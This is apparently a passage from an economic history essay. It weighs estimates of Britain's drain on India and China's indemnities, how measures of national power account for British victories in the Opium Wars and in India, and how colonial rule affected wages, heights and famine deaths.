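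Two recent reconstructions cover the earlier period. Nogues-Marco separated the Company's trade debts from its debts for governing India. She started from an existing estimate that trade debts had reached £30 million by 1815, treated the rest of the Company's debt as government debt, and adjusted the government debt by each year's budget deficit or surplus. By 1858 the trade debts, her measure of the exports Britain never paid for, equalled 13 percent of India's annual GDP. They built up over a century, so they average little more than 0.1 percent of 1858 GDP a year. They exclude pensions and other charges in England, which she counts as government spending.

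Nievas and Piketty reconstructed what each country paid to and received from others since 1800, known as its balance of payments. They estimate that Britain's net transfers from abroad, above all from India, totaled 58 percent of its 1840 GDP between 1800 and 1840, or about 1.5 percent of that GDP a year. They put the total from 1800 to 1914 at 42 percent of 1914 GDP, a lower figure because Britain's economy had grown so much.

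The total here depends as much on how services are treated as Patnaik's does on interest. Between 1800 and 1914, Britain's surplus on shipping, insurance and other services added up to 118 percent of its 1914 GDP. Counting that income as a transfer, on the view that British shippers owed it to the navy and the empire, would raise the total from 42 to 160 percent. Treating pensions and administration as services that India bought would instead bring it well below 42 percent. Nievas and Piketty acknowledge that transfers are hard to separate from other income, since the Company was at once a shipper, an investor and a tax collector.

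### Did India get anything for the money?

Tirthankar Roy, whose estimates of Indian cloth output appear above, argues on the website History Reclaimed that nearly all the money that left India in the nineteenth century bought something. Loans raised in London carried lower interest than loans in India, and the profits that British firms sent home came from businesses that also created income in India. He counts only payments above a fair price as a drain, and he sees no good way to measure them. However, Gadre reports that Roy accepts India made some payments without adequate return in 1857–65 and 1872–84.

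Another critic, the historian K. N. Chaudhuri, objected that Naoroji's accounting ignored capital flows, payments for services, and the income that Indians earned from exporting. The economic historian Dharma Kumar thought that the trade figures did imply a drain in the first half of the nineteenth century, but that it need not have caused India's poverty.

The strength of Roy's argument depends on what the money bought. A government that borrows £100 for a canal at 4 percent in London instead of 8 percent in Bombay saves £4 a year and has a canal. If it borrows the same amount at 4 percent to put down a revolt against itself, taxpayers owe £4 a year without gaining a canal. Britain charged India for suppressing the revolt of 1857, and Nievas and Piketty warn that later interest on such debts looks in the accounts like an ordinary return on capital. Nearly 70 percent of the Company's spending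 in India went to the army. Even a fair price is a poor defence of purchases that Indians never agreed to. As Naoroji complained, in a passage that Daunton (2023) quotes in a lecture, they had no say in how the government spent their taxes.

Even so, an independent India would have needed an army, foreign ships and probably foreign loans. The case for a drain is therefore strongest before 1833, when the Company bought exports with tax money, and weaker for the later home charges. Maddison's 1 percent counts the whole export surplus as a loss, which probably overstates the unpaid part. (There is an error in the other direction too, because new British lending paid for some of India's imports and so made the surplus smaller than the payments.)

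### If the money had stayed in India

The effect on growth is roughly

extra growth = share of income kept × part of it invested × return on the investment

If India had kept 1 percent of its national income each year and invested it all at a return of 10 to 20 percent, its economy would have grown 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year faster. That would have closed between an eighth and a quarter of India's 0.8-point growth gap with the world from 1820 to 1913. Nievas and Piketty use a similar rule, in which spending 1 percent of GDP on education adds 0.1 to 0.15 points to annual growth.

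The table applies other assumptions to Maddison's GDP figures, with output in other countries unchanged. India's actual share in 1913 was 7.5 percent.

| Income kept, percent a year | Part invested | Extra growth at returns of 10 to 20 percent, points a year | India's share of world output in 1913, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one twentieth | 0.005 to 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | all | 0.05 to 0.1 | 7.8 to 8.1 |
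| 1 | all | 0.1 to 0.2 | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| 6 | half | 0.3 to 0.6 | 9.6 to 12.3 |

The first row assumes that Indians would have saved the same share of the money as they did of the rest of their income. That share was about 5 percent if 1 percent of income was a fifth of net savings. On this assumption the drain hardly affected growth, though without it Indians could have consumed more. The second row assumes that half of the payments bought services India would have wanted anyway.

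The last row adds the salaries and profits that British residents spent in India, which Maddison puts at 5 percent of national income. Most of that money would have gone to an Indian elite if the British had left. The effect would be as large as the table shows only if that elite had invested half of it.

Returns of 10 to 20 percent are also optimistic. Bombay's cotton mills earned less, though canals and schools may have earned more than the mills. The table's estimates depend on the investments earning enough to cover their own upkeep. If the same 1 percent of income also had to replace the 4 percent of capital that wore out each year, the extra capital would have levelled off at about 22 percent of a year's output. Indian output in 1913 would then have been about 2 to 4.5 percent higher, instead of 10 to 20 percent.

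Indonesia provides a rough check, because the Netherlands took a far larger share of its output than Britain took of India's. By Maddison's measure, the Dutch drain was 7.4 percent of Indonesian net domestic product in 1868–72 and 10.3 percent in 1926–30. Yet Indonesian output per person grew by 0.42 percent a year between 1820 and 1913, compared with 0.25 percent in India. Europeans living in Indonesia raised the average, but the incomes of Indonesians themselves still grew by about 0.3 percent a year. Indonesia might have grown much faster without the drain, but if transfers were the main thing holding colonies back, it would probably have grown more slowly than India.

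### China's indemnities

China paid mainly through indemnities, lump sums that the victors demanded after wars. Britain imposed one in 1842, but the largest came at the end of the century. The indemnity Japan imposed in 1895 equaled a third of Japanese GDP, and China had to borrow abroad to pay it. China's economy was about four times the size of Japan's, so the indemnity was roughly 8 percent of Chinese GDP. Repaying a loan of that size over 36 years at 5 percent interest would take about half a percent of GDP a year.

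Tripling this figure allows for the even larger indemnity after China's war with the foreign powers in 1900. If China had instead invested 1.5 percent of its GDP each year at a return of 10 to 20 percent, it would have grown 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster, which is at most a fifth of the gap between its growth and the world's after 1870. The timing also limits how much indemnities can explain, since more than half of China's loss of share had happened by 1870.

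Colonial transfers probably hurt the Chinese government more than the economy as a whole. Treaties kept tariffs low, and a customs service under a British inspector general set aside much of the revenue for indemnities. This left the state with less to spend on railways, schools or an army.

### What the transfers did for Britain

The transfers could also have widened the gap by speeding up growth in Britain. The historian Irfan Habib, whose work Nogues-Marco discusses, put British investment around 1801 at no more than about 7 percent of GDP, so transfers of 1.5 percent of GDP could have paid for about a fifth of it. But Peter Marshall, a historian of the Company, replied that Britain had plenty of capital and that extra capital was not a major factor in late eighteenth-century industrial growth. Broadberry and Zhai's finding that rising efficiency drove British growth before the 1830s supports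 him.

Any boost the transfers gave to British growth would have had a tiny effect on India's relative position. Even if Britain had invested all the transfers and earned a 20 percent return, its economy would have grown only 0.3 percentage points a year faster. Britain produced 5 to 9 percent of world output in the nineteenth century, so this would have raised world growth by less than 0.03 percentage points a year.

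The transfers mattered more for Britain's wealth abroad. Until 1840 they brought in slightly more than its foreign investments earned, and British investors could then reinvest the returns for decades. Nievas and Piketty calculate that without colonial transfers Europe would have been a large net debtor by 1914, with South and South-East Asia among its main creditors. Their simulation assumes that Europe would have kept buying as much on credit, which is doubtful. In Monthly Review, Utsa and Prabhat Patnaik argue that from the late nineteenth century Britain used its colonies' export earnings to finance industry in Europe and in regions of European settlement. This is a more plausible way for the drain to have raised growth elsewhere, but those countries also had their own savings, and how much depended on colonial money is unknown.

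### The cost of having no government of its own

Transfers were only part of what India's taxes paid for. By the 1850s its government collected about 8.5 percent of GDP, the same share as Britain's government did. After the costs of collection, military spending probably took nearly 5 percent of GDP, while roads, canals and other public works received about 3 percent of the government's spending. Spending a fifth of the army's budget on useful investment instead would have done as much for growth as ending a drain of 1 percent of GDP.

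A government that pursued development could have taken steps that cost little money. Maddison blames the British administration for neglecting technical education, and British firms for their reluctance to train Indians as managers. Naoroji similarly wrote that British rule deprived Indians of "Wealth, Work, and Wisdom". When foreigners held the senior posts, Indians lost both the salaries and the experience that came with them. Lack of that experience could lower the return on every other investment, and none of the estimates of the drain includes this effect.

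Self-government did not guarantee better policy, however. China kept its own government and fell behind faster than India. The British also eventually increased India's irrigated area about eightfold. Maddison thinks a modernizing Indian elite might have served the country better if the British had left 50 years earlier, but that without British rule such an elite was unlikely to have emerged after the Mughal empire collapsed. This is a guess, and he acknowledges that his conclusions are open to dispute. If he is right, the lack of a development-minded state did most of its harm in the half-century before independence in 1947. By the start of that period, India had already lost about half of its 1820 share of world output.

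## Which measure of output predicted military power

Britain imposed its will on India and China while both still produced a large share of world output. The table lists the main events alongside shares of world output, which are rough because they are interpolated between the years Maddison estimated.

| | Event | Losing country's share of world output, percent | Britain's share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
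| 1757–65 | The East India Company takes Bengal | India, 20 | 4 |
| 1818 | The Company defeats the Marathas for the last time | India, 16 | 5 |
| 1842 | Britain wins the First Opium War | China, 25 to 28 | 6 |
| 1849 | The Company annexes the Punjab | India, 14 | 7 |
| 1860 | Britain and France occupy Beijing | China, about 20 | 8 |

### From Plassey to Beijing

In June 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, two thirds of them Indian, against the Bengal ruler's army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. Most of that army stood aside because its commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides. The British made him ruler in return. In 1764 the East India Company beat the combined forces of a later Bengal ruler, the neighbouring state of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, and in 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

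The rest of the conquest took more than 80 years. The Company fought four wars against Mysore in the south between 1767 and 1799, and three against the Marathas, a confederacy that dominated central and western India, between 1775 and 1818. By then it ruled nearly all of India outside the north-west, directly or through treaties with local princes. Two wars in the 1840s against the Sikh kingdom of the Punjab completed the conquest.

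The Chinese government confined European trade to the port of Canton. British merchants sold opium there, most of it from India, and the proceeds helped pay for tea. In 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium. Britain sent a fleet the next year. The expedition grew to roughly 20,000 soldiers and sailors, including Indian regiments, while the Chinese army had some 800,000 men on paper.

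In the summer of 1842 the British fleet sailed up the Yangzi and took Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal that carried grain to Beijing. With the British outside Nanjing, the court accepted their terms. China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid an indemnity, and further treaties fixed low tariffs and exempted British subjects from Chinese courts. The dynasty fought a second war from 1856 to 1860, while it was also fighting the Taiping rebels. British and French troops occupied Beijing, burned the emperor's Summer Palace and forced China to open more ports.

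When Britain defeated China in 1842, China's economy was still more than four times the size of Britain's, and China had lost less than a third of the share of world output it would lose by 1950. Its falling share therefore cannot explain much of the defeat. Perhaps total output was the wrong measure, and China had already fallen behind on another economic measure.

### Four ways to score a country

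Scholars of international relations have long looked for a single number to stand for national power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reviews these efforts and warns that such a number is hard to construct because power has many dimensions.

GDP is the simplest candidate. A country with more output can feed more soldiers and buy more guns, but GDP also includes the food everyone else needs to survive.

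Political scientists have mostly used the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores from 1816 to 2022. A country's score is the average of its shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending.

In the two-country world, suppose Lowland has 80 percent of the people, 50 percent of the townspeople, 10 percent of the iron and steel, 20 percent of the energy use, 60 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the military spending. Its CINC score is 43 percent. If Lowland drafts farmers until it has 80 percent of the soldiers, its score rises to 47 percent, even if it has no rifles for them. CINC also can't be applied to the First Opium War, because the project does not count China as a member of the international system until 1860.

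A third approach subtracts what people need to survive:

surplus = GDP − (subsistence income × population)

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed such a measure, surplus domestic product, in 2020. PoliSciData's *Bread Before Guns*, a summary of their article, explains that GDP does not show how much a state can use for arms.

The last candidate multiplies GDP by GDP per person. Bairoch suggested combining the two in 1976, since he thought that the volume of output alone was no expression of a nation's economic strength. The American political scientist Michael Beckley revived the idea in 2018. With P for population and y for GDP per person, GDP is P × y, so

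score = GDP × GDP per person = P × y²

Doubling the population doubles the score, but doubling income per person quadruples it. If China has 16 times as many people as Britain, Britain scores higher once its people are on average more than four times as rich as China's. For Britain to have the higher total GDP, they would have to be more than 16 times as rich.

### Britain and China on each measure

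The inputs below come from Maddison, including the population and income figures in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*. The inputs for China in 1850 are a population of 412 million and the annual income of $600 per person that he assumed until then. Subsistence is $400 per person a year, also his figure.

| | 1820 | 1850 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, millions of people | 21.2 | 27.2 | 31.4 |
| Britain, GDP per person, dollars | 1,706 | 2,330 | 3,190 |
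| China, millions of people | 381 | 412 | 358 |
| China, GDP per person, dollars | 600 | 600 | 530 |
| China's GDP as a multiple of Britain's | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| China's surplus as a multiple of Britain's | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| China's GDP × GDP per person as a multiple of Britain's | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

GDP puts China ahead of Britain throughout, even in 1870, ten years after foreign troops had occupied China's capital. The other two measures put Britain clearly ahead by 1870. On Beckley's index, which multiplies GDP by GDP per person, the two countries were level in 1850. But interpolating to 1840 leaves China about 30 percent ahead on that index, so it wrongly predicts a Chinese victory in the First Opium War, which began in 1839.

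But the result depends on the data. With Broadberry and colleagues' income estimates for 1840, and without Ireland, China's lead shrinks to about 20 percent. The 2018 update of Maddison's database, as cited by the blog Northern Economist, puts China's GDP in 1820 at $325 billion and Britain's at $69 billion, in 2011 prices. Those figures put China's score only about 20 percent above Britain's that year. If both scores then grew as they do in the older data, Britain led by nearly 40 percent in 1840.

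Squaring income per person also magnifies errors in the income estimates. If China's income per person relative to Britain's was really 20 percent higher than estimated, its relative score rises by 44 percent. The surplus measure is even more sensitive for a country so close to subsistence. Raising the subsistence line from $400 to $500 halves China's surplus in 1820 and makes the two countries' surpluses roughly equal in 1840.

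Town populations provide some independent evidence of the size of the surplus, since townspeople eat food that others grow. In 1800, according to *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, 10.6 percent of Western Europeans lived in towns of more than 10,000 people, compared with 3.8 percent of the Chinese. China had nearly three times as many people, so the two regions had about the same number of townspeople. That suggests China's surplus was well above Britain's but stood out much less than its GDP did.

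None of these adjustments explains how one-sided the war was. The British won nearly every engagement and lost far more men to disease than to the Chinese army, whereas a lead of 20 or 40 percent in either direction should have meant a hard fight.

### Beckley's tests

Beckley prefers his index because a large population is expensive as well as useful. A government has to feed, police and protect its people before it can send resources abroad. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book about American power, quotes his plan to draw up a balance sheet for each country and subtract its liabilities from its assets. Historical data on those liabilities are scarce, so he uses GDP times GDP per person as a shortcut, with income per person as a proxy for how efficiently a country turns resources into military strength.

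Beckley had earlier found that income per person predicts performance in battle. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2010), he found that among countries with the same GDP per person, neither democracy nor Western culture explained differences in military power, and democracy even seemed to make countries weaker. This evidence suggests that armies from rich democracies had fought well because their countries were rich.

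In his 2018 article, Beckley compared the measures on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. His index predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross measures such as GDP and CINC. He also reran recent studies from leading journals with his index in place of their measure of power, and the statistical fit improved in most of them. His case studies include Britain and China from 1839 to 1911. The index does well over the period as a whole, since Britain pulled far ahead by 1870, but the British victory came at the start of the period.

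Beckley's tests have two weaknesses. First, countries that expect to lose badly often give in without fighting, so the wars that happen are an unusual sample. Beckley blames many of them on "false optimism", in which both sides think they can win. Second, some other factor could cause both wealth and victory. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, point out that an incompetent government can both hold back GDP and lose wars. In that case, a poor country might keep losing even if it suddenly became richer.

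Federle and colleagues got around this problem by studying sudden gains that had nothing to do with good government. When the world price of oil rises, an oil exporter becomes richer whether its rulers are competent or not. They compared each of 742 pairings of countries in military disputes between 1977 and 2013 with itself at different times, so that lasting differences between the two countries could not affect the result. A gain worth 10 percent of a country's GDP, relative to its opponent's, raised the country's chance of winning instead of drawing by 3.2 percentage points.

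Libya's wars against Chad illustrate the mechanism. Libya, an oil exporter, won one around 1980, when oil prices were high. It lost another in 1987, after Saudi Arabia had driven the price down and Libya could no longer pay cash for Soviet weapons.

The study found that about half of such gains reached the government and about a tenth reached the military. If money helps only through military spending, extra military spending equal to 10 percent of GDP would raise the chance of winning by about 32 percentage points. These results are strong evidence that resources matter and that most of a country's output never reaches its military. Only 1.4 percent of these disputes were full-scale wars, so the figures may not apply to a war of conquest.

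### Taxes, iron and steam

China's government controlled very little of the country's output. Around 1840 it recorded about 40 million taels of tax revenue a year, worth some £13 million, while the British government raised about £50 million. Broadberry and colleagues' figures for income per person at that date imply that the British state took about a tenth of national output and the Chinese state under 1 percent. Chinese local officials collected much more in surcharges, but the court could not use that money for a war.

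China's revenue could have bought roughly 40 percent more rice at home than Britain's could have bought in Britain, but less than a tenth as much iron, because rice was cheap in China and iron was expensive. This calculation is crude, but it fits the fact that China could keep 800,000 men on its rolls without being able to give them modern guns.

Revenue had become more important in war well before this. Federle and colleagues cite work by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth, who argue that new military technology made battlefield success depend more on money, which led rulers to build better tax systems. Britain had built such a system, and by 1840 it also had industrial weapons to spend the money on.

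The best-known steamer was the *Nemesis*, an iron ship owned by the East India Company. It needed only about six feet of water, so it could enter rivers and channels that larger warships could not. Steamers could also tow sailing ships against wind and current. Without them, the fleet would have had a much harder time reaching Zhenjiang, where it threatened Beijing's grain supply. This small class of ships thus gave Britain a way to pressure a court 600 miles to the north, and building them took a negligible share of British output.

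Naval reach also let Britain choose where to fight. China had to guard thousands of miles of coast with garrisons scattered among many small posts, and reinforcements came overland on foot. The British could attack one port with their whole force, capture it, and sail to the next. China had no way to attack Britain, or even Britain's bases in India and Singapore. All four indices give each country a single score that applies everywhere, so they leave out this advantage.

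Britain's aims were limited as well. It wanted trade, territory for a port, and compensation, all of which the court could grant without giving up the throne. Occupying all of China would have required an army many times larger, and Britain never attempted it.

### How Indian taxes paid for the conquest of India

India's 20 percent of world output in the 1750s was divided among rival states that had replaced the Mughal empire. Britain fought one of them, Bengal, which had perhaps 30 million people. At Maddison's average Indian income, Bengal's GDP was about $16 billion, slightly below Britain's. On Beckley's index, Britain was about three times as strong as Bengal, which makes its victory much less puzzling than a comparison with all of India would suggest.

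Even that comparison is a little misleading, because the British government did not send its whole army to Bengal. The Company had a few thousand men, an alliance with discontented nobles and bankers, and control of the sea. After 1765 it also had Bengal's taxes, which it used to hire Indian soldiers (sepoys). British officers trained them to fight in European formations. These soldiers won new territory, and its taxes paid for more soldiers. On the eve of the revolt of 1857, about five in six soldiers in British India were Indian.

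Conquest changed who controlled India's output without changing how much India produced, so an index of output would not have shown it. The fields and workshops that had supported Bengal's ruler now supported the Company's next campaign. Even if India's share of world output had stayed at 20 percent for the whole period, Indians would still have lost control of their government.

Beckley's index works badly in this case. Adding a province of 30 million people with the average Indian income of 1820 lowers Britain's score by about 14 percent, because it reduces average income so much. The index therefore implies that taking Bengal made Britain weaker. But Britain could leave Bengal's people as poor as before and tax them to pay for an army.

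Better weapons explain less of the conquest of India than of the war with China. Mysore destroyed a Company force at Pollilur in 1780 and used iron-cased rockets that the British later copied. The Marathas hired European officers and had good artillery. But the Company could usually pay its troops on time and find an Indian ally. Hyderabad and the Marathas helped it fight Mysore in the early 1790s. Hyderabad helped again in 1799, and the Company then went to war with the Marathas.

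### Why Europe was good at war

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), the economic historian Philip Hoffman tries to explain why Europeans led in military technology long before they led in industry. He notes that gunpowder came from China and that armies across Eurasia used it expertly. Yet by the 1700s Europeans dominated the technology. Competition alone can't be the reason, since rulers fought wars almost everywhere.

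Hoffman models war as a tournament. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), he describes a contest in which spending more on fighting improves the odds of winning. Let two rulers compete for a prize worth V, with each one's chance of winning equal to that ruler's share of the total military effort. Each unit of effort costs them c₁ and c₂. This cost is partly political, since a ruler may have to bargain with nobles or face a tax revolt. If each chooses the most profitable level of effort, then

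total effort = V / (c₁ + c₂)

first ruler's expected gain = V × (c₂ / (c₁ + c₂))² − fixed cost of going to war

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost of fighting is 10, and each unit of effort costs either ruler 1. Together they put in 50 units, and each can expect to gain 15 after the fixed cost, so both fight, and will fight again whenever a new prize appears. If each unit of effort instead costs the second ruler 4, that ruler could expect to gain only 4 before the fixed cost, and so backs down. The first ruler then gets the prize without a war, and neither spends anything on weapons.

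Rulers also learn by fighting. The more they spend on guns, ships and fortresses, the more they learn about what works, and their rivals copy it. Military technology therefore improves fastest where rulers are evenly matched, prizes are large and taxes are politically easy to raise. Europe had several rulers in this position for centuries. GDP doesn't appear in the equations, so a small economy can become good at war if its rulers can raise money easily and have evenly matched rivals.

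China usually had no equal in East Asia. Its most persistent enemies were nomads from the steppe, whom Ming emperors fought 97 percent of the time by Hoffman's count. Early guns were of little use against mounted archers who had no towns to besiege, so China had good reason to spend on other things. A review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* on the economic history site EH.net finds his account of China quite convincing. It stresses China's low taxes, low naval spending, and uneven investment in gunpowder, whose effects became plain in the Opium Wars.

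India is harder for the model to explain, because its rulers fought constantly in the eighteenth century and used plenty of guns. Hoffman answers that they had started behind and struggled to raise revenue, since local strongmen kept much of it and relatives fought over the throne. The Company's success in paying its army fits this explanation. But the explanation depends heavily on the political difficulty of taxation, which nobody can observe directly, so there is a danger of inferring it from who won.

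Scheidel (2017), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, another review of the book, notes that a century earlier Europeans had controlled four fifths of the world's land outside Antarctica. The tournament best explains the expansion up to about 1800. Economic growth and military skill are much harder to separate in the nineteenth century, because steamships and mass-produced rifles came from industrialization.

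### Where economic weight does decide wars

The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known case for the opposite view in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that the side with more productive resources has repeatedly won the long coalition wars to dominate Europe or the world, and that states therefore rise and fall as military powers along with their relative economic strength, though sometimes after a delay. He also allowed for geography, morale, alliances and leadership, and rejected crude economic determinism.

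The First World War fits his argument well. In Maddison's figures for 1913, Britain, France and the Russian empire produced about $600 billion. Germany produced $237 billion, and its side's total reaches only about $400 billion even counting Austria and all of eastern Europe. When the United States entered the war in 1917, before Russia dropped out, the Allies had nearly three times their enemies' output. *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a survey of research by economic historians, also concludes that resources were important in deciding both world wars.

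The combatants in these wars used a much larger share of their output than those in the Opium Wars. Federle and colleagues cite estimates that the leading economies devoted 30 to 60 percent of national income to the First World War and up to 70 percent to the Second. When both sides take half of their output, the larger economy has the larger war effort. In 1840, the British state took a tenth of output and the Chinese state less than a hundredth, so China gained no advantage from an economy four or five times as large. Kennedy's claim concerns the resources each side mobilized, so China's defeat is less of a counterexample than it seems.

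A long war also gives a country with a large economy time to recover from early defeats by copying the enemy's weapons, training new officers and finding allies. China did not have that time in 1842, because Britain needed to win only a few battles before the court decided that peace was better than more fighting. Japan also fought short wars near its own bases when it defeated China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05, though its economy was much smaller than either opponent's.

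Even in a long war between great powers, income per person mattered. Germany and the Russian empire had almost equal GDPs in 1913, but Russia had far more people, and Germany's income per person was about two and a half times as high. Beckley's index puts Germany ahead by the same factor. Russia struggled to supply both its army and its cities, and collapsed in 1917 while Germany was also fighting in the west. Germany then lost to a coalition that had much larger total output and included countries at least as rich as Germany.

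## How people lived in countries that lost share

China and India lost most of their share of world output between 1820 and 1950, but GDP per person fell by only a quarter in China and rose slightly in India. The per-person figures are Maddison's, in 1990 international dollars.

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 600 | 530 | 552 | 448 |
| India | 533 | 533 | 673 | 619 |
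| Britain | 1,706 | 3,190 | 4,921 | 6,939 |

The newer series from Bolt and van Zanden also shows China a quarter poorer in 1950 than in 1820, and much of the fall came after 1900. On average, Chinese and Indians in 1950 lived about as poorly as their ancestors 130 years earlier, while people in Britain had become four times richer. But these averages include landlords, merchants and foreign officials, so they may not reflect how labourers fared.

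### What a labourer's wage could buy

Allen, Bassino and colleagues, in *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925*, compared unskilled workers in Chinese, European, Japanese and Indian cities. They first worked out the cheapest way for an adult to survive for a year. In Beijing this "bare bones" basket held 179 kilograms of sorghum, in Suzhou and Canton 171 kilograms of rice, and in northern Europe 155 kilograms of oats. To this they added beans, a little meat or fish, some oil or butter, soap, three metres of cotton cloth, candles, lamp oil and fuel. Each basket provides about 1,940 kilocalories a day. The "welfare ratio" is then

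welfare ratio = (daily wage × 250) / (cost of one basket × 1.05 × 3)

where 250 is the number of days worked in a year, the 5 percent covers rent, and three baskets feed a man, a woman and two small children. At a ratio of 1, a man working full time can just keep his family alive.

Government rules of 1769 set the pay of an unskilled building worker in Beijing at about 2.85 grams of silver a day, or 712 grams a year. A basket of goods cost 183 grams around 1750, so a family needed 575 grams a year, and the worker's pay was 1.24 times that amount.

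The Chinese wages come from scattered sources, including piece rates that cloth pressers in Suzhou carved on stone, 63 payments by the Dutch East India Company to workers in Canton, and official pay scales for 945 districts. Officials often set one wage for many counties, so the scales may reflect policy more than the market.

Allen and colleagues compare workers' earnings with the cost of supporting a family at subsistence. By this ratio, Chinese cities in the eighteenth century tied with Italian ones for the lowest living standards in the comparison. The ratio was between 2.5 and 3 in Oxford and higher still in London. Workers in the Yangzi Delta did no better than those in Beijing or Canton, which counts against Pomeranz's view that the delta kept pace with England. Beijing's ratio kept falling until the Taiping rebellion, when it reached a level that threatened survival, and then slowly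 recovered. Over two centuries, living standards in China changed little overall. Workers across Asia gained something after 1870, but not enough to reach the standard of London in 1750.

Some of the fall in China's real wages came well before the country began to lose share. Liu's *Wages, labour markets, and living standards in China, 1530-1840* finds two large falls, in the 1620s–1650s and the 1740s–1760s, and little change in the other decades.

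India's pattern is similar. *Poverty or Prosperity in Northern India?* (De Zwart and Lucassen 2020) uses more than 7,500 wages from British and Dutch archives. It finds that real wages in northern India fell gradually from the late seventeenth century until the Bengal famine of 1769–70, and stagnated in the nineteenth century. *After da Gama* (Carvalhal, Lucassen and De Zwart 2024) finds that real wages in western India were already low and falling in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries.

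### How the basket changes the answer

Whether these workers count as destitute depends on assumptions about what the basket contains, how much of it each family member needs and how many days a year people worked. In *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, a study of wages, heights and deaths in five world regions, Sullivan and Hickel (2023) allow a full basket for each of four family members, because children need more than half of one to grow up healthy. De Zwart and Lucassen also calculate wages for 360 working days, since their sources suggest that Indian labourers worked 30 days a month. Allen and colleagues price a "respectable" basket with bread, eggs, beer or rice wine, and several times as much meat.

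The table applies these choices to the Beijing builder, and to a London worker whose ratio on the original method is 4.

| Basket, number per family and days worked | Beijing | London |
|---|---|---|
| Bare bones, 3 baskets, 250 days | 1.24 | 4.0 |
| Bare bones, 4 baskets, 250 days | 0.93 | 3.0 |
| Bare bones, 4 baskets, 360 days | 1.34 | 4.3 |
| Respectable, 3 baskets, 250 days | 0.45 | 1.5 |

The Beijing family moves back and forth across the poverty line, but the London family is always a little more than three times as well off. Welfare ratios are therefore better evidence of the gap between countries than of the number of people in poverty.

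Ratios of wages to living costs also depend on which staple food is priced. The historian Sivramkrishna estimates that a farm labourer's wage in Mysore around 1800 bought nearly twice as much of the grains that poor people ate as it did of coarse rice. The ratios also assume one male earner. Even working 360 days a year, men in northern India sometimes earned too little to feed a family, so women and children must have earned a good part of the income.

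In *Absolute Poverty*, Allen proposes a newer method that fixes the nutrients a person needs and uses a computer to find the cheapest foods that supply them at each date. Using this method instead of a fixed sum of dollars can reverse the trend in measured poverty. Between 1990 and 2005, poverty in China fell from 66 percent to 19 percent on the World Bank's line of $1.90 a day, but rose from 0.2 percent to 24 percent on a basic-needs line because food had become relatively more expensive. Both basic-needs figures come from the economic historian Michail Moatsos, who doubts the 1990 figure because Chinese shops may not have had the goods at the official prices that year.

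### Heights, famines and length of life

Adult height depends partly on food and disease in childhood, so it offers evidence on people who never earned a wage. In the estimates Sullivan and Hickel use, Chinese men became 2.2 centimetres shorter after the Opium Wars and regained the loss only in the 1930s and 1940s. Indian heights rose from the 1840s to the 1870s and then fell sharply. The Indian series starts too late to cover the first decades of British rule. Sullivan and Hickel compare it with Harappan skeletons from 2000–1000 BCE, which are weak evidence of how tall Indians were in 1750.

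Deaths changed far more than wages did. China had one or two great famines a decade in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and six or seven a decade from the 1840s. One estimate cited by Sullivan and Hickel puts the fall in population between 1852 and 1870 at 82 million, while Maddison's figures imply about 54 million. War explains much of that loss. Drought in 1876–79 then killed perhaps 9 to 13 million more people in the north. The Qing state had kept large public grain stores in the eighteenth century but had let them run down by the time of the drought.

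In India the monsoon failed in the same years. According to Roy, in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, 1877 was the driest year between 1871 and 1978, with rainfall 30 percent below normal. Further droughts in 1896 and 1899 brought famine to the Deccan, the dry plateau of central and southern India. Demographers have reconstructed the death toll from censuses:

| | 1881–90 | 1891–1900 | 1901–10 | 1911–20 |
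|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy in India, years | 26.7 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 21.9 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 37.2 | 44.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 |

Indian GDP per person grew by 27 percent between 1870 and 1921, or about half a percent a year. This growth did not help labourers who had no work or savings when the rains failed.

From these death rates, Sullivan and Hickel calculate 50 million excess deaths between 1891 and 1920, using the death rate of the 1880s as the baseline. They get 165 million if they use the death rate of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England instead and also count excess deaths in the 1880s. The lower figure is easier to defend, because there is no evidence that India, with its malaria and cholera, ever had a death rate as low as England's. But even the lower figure includes 21 million deaths from the decade of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

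### The dispute over colonial rule

Sullivan and Hickel argue that most labourers could support a family until European expansion destroyed their livelihoods, and that extreme poverty was never the normal human condition. They say lasting recovery in poor countries came only with the anti-colonial and socialist movements of the mid-twentieth century. This contradicts Moatsos, who estimates that world poverty was 72 percent in 1820 and declined from then on. Sullivan and Hickel object that he projects the incomes of the poor from national income. When a landlord encloses a forest and sells the timber, for example, GDP rises, but villagers lose firewood and food that GDP did not include.

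The objection is sound, but their own evidence on Indian poverty has problems too. They cite Allen's estimate that 23 percent of people in Bihar were below a basic-needs line in 1810, compared with over half of all Indians in the 1980s. This compares one region with a whole country, and the 1980s were more than 30 years after independence. The timing of the fall in wages does not fit well either, since wages in northern India fell mostly before British rule and those in the Yangzi Delta fell long before the Opium War. De Zwart and Lucassen conclude that if the colonial state is to blame, it is for failing to improve a situation that had already deteriorated.

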